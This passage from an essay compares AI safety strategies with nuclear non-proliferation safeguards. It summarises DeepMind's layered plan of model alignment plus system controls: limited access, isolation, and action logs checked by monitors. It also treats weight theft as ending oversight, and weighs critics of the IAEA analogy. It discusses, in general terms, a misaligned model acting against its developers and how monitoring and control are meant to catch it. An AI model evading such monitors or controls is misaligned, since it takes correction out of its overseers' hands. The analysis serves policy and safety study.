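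Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment, one in the model and one in the system around it. To align the model, developers would assess its work as well as they can, use the assessments to train it, and look for unusual situations in which it might still go wrong. Shah and colleagues think this could be enough in principle, but "in practice there will remain some holes". People find it hard to judge work beyond their own ability, and they may be biased even on simple questions. A model may also behave badly in situations that its training did not cover.

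At the system level, they would therefore treat the model like an employee who might be working for someone else. They would give it only the access its task requires, run it in an isolated environment, and log its actions for monitors to check. Like OpenAI, they are wary of training the model on what its monitors find.

Their plan against misuse is also layered, combining trained refusals with monitoring, limits on who may use a dangerous capability, and protection of the weights against theft. Ideally, they would remove the capability altogether, but in 2025 they called this technically elusive and feared it could damage useful abilities. O'Brien and colleagues had more success that year by filtering the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though only with small models.

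INPRO's reason for not relying on design is that a state would still have material to divert. This reason applies to AI misuse, since a useful model has abilities that somebody could turn to harm, but not to alignment. If a model had no harmful aims, nobody would need to guard against them. DeepMind wants the outer defences because it cannot be sure that training has worked. Better evidence could reduce that doubt, whereas the plutonium at Rokkasho would still be there to divert.

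INPRO's other reason, that inspection is no barrier after a breakout, applies much better to AI. If somebody steals a model's weights, the company can no longer monitor what the model does, and the only remaining protection is what training put into the model or left out. As with open-weight models, a missing capability would be the more dependable of the two.

A model too weak to do serious damage needs neither line of defence. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought developers could still make this argument for existing models, but that it might soon stop applying. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 fell far short of what they call severe harm, meaning significant harm to humanity, but it made the argument harder to rely on.

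DeepMind's position also differs from INPRO's in who does the checking. DeepMind would run both of its lines of defence itself, much as if a host state operated the reactor and also watched the cameras. Its monitors could catch a misaligned model, but a foreign government would need somebody outside the company to check whether DeepMind was keeping to an agreement. Shah and colleagues leave governance out of their plan but consider it at least as important as the technical work, because an attacker who meets strong defences at one company can switch to a less careful competitor's model.

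### What the critics get right

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly object to the idea that governments could control AI through an agency like the IAEA. Comparing built-in and outside barriers does not require accepting that idea, and Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can show, for example, that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But some of the objections still affect the comparison.

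Klyman and Piliero say nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, but a model that helps design medicines could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Their claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is overstated, since Japan built its Rokkasho plant to recycle fuel. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that states had to negotiate it. The argument over high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is a current example.

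Their objection still weakens the comparison between denatured uranium and a model that lacks a capability. A fuel company can dilute uranium and still sell working fuel, but a developer that removed everything an attacker could use from a programming model would have little left to sell. The comparison holds best for narrow subjects that few customers need, such as parts of biology relevant to weapons.

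The AI Frontiers article objects that AI has no ingredient that governments can restrict the way they restrict plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace computing power. Chips that inspectors don't know about are a serious problem for compute accounting.

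*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful. In Hatz's summary, verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear tasks inspectors have managed before, if they concentrate on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance. The AI Frontiers article also acknowledges that export controls delay competitors. It counts this against the nuclear framework, but many nuclear specialists claim only that proliferation-resistant design delays proliferation.

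Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objects that safeguards like the IAEA's cannot work on something intangible. This objection is strong for published weights, which anyone can copy, but much weaker for the physical chips in data centres.

Private companies also play a much larger part in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. Under the NPT, a government is responsible for all the nuclear material in its territory, but nobody has a comparable duty for AI models. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

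They would rather have governments agree on how to behave than try to restrict the technology. One of their models is a Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest that countries could give similar notice before large training runs. Such notice would also resemble the early design information that states must give the IAEA.
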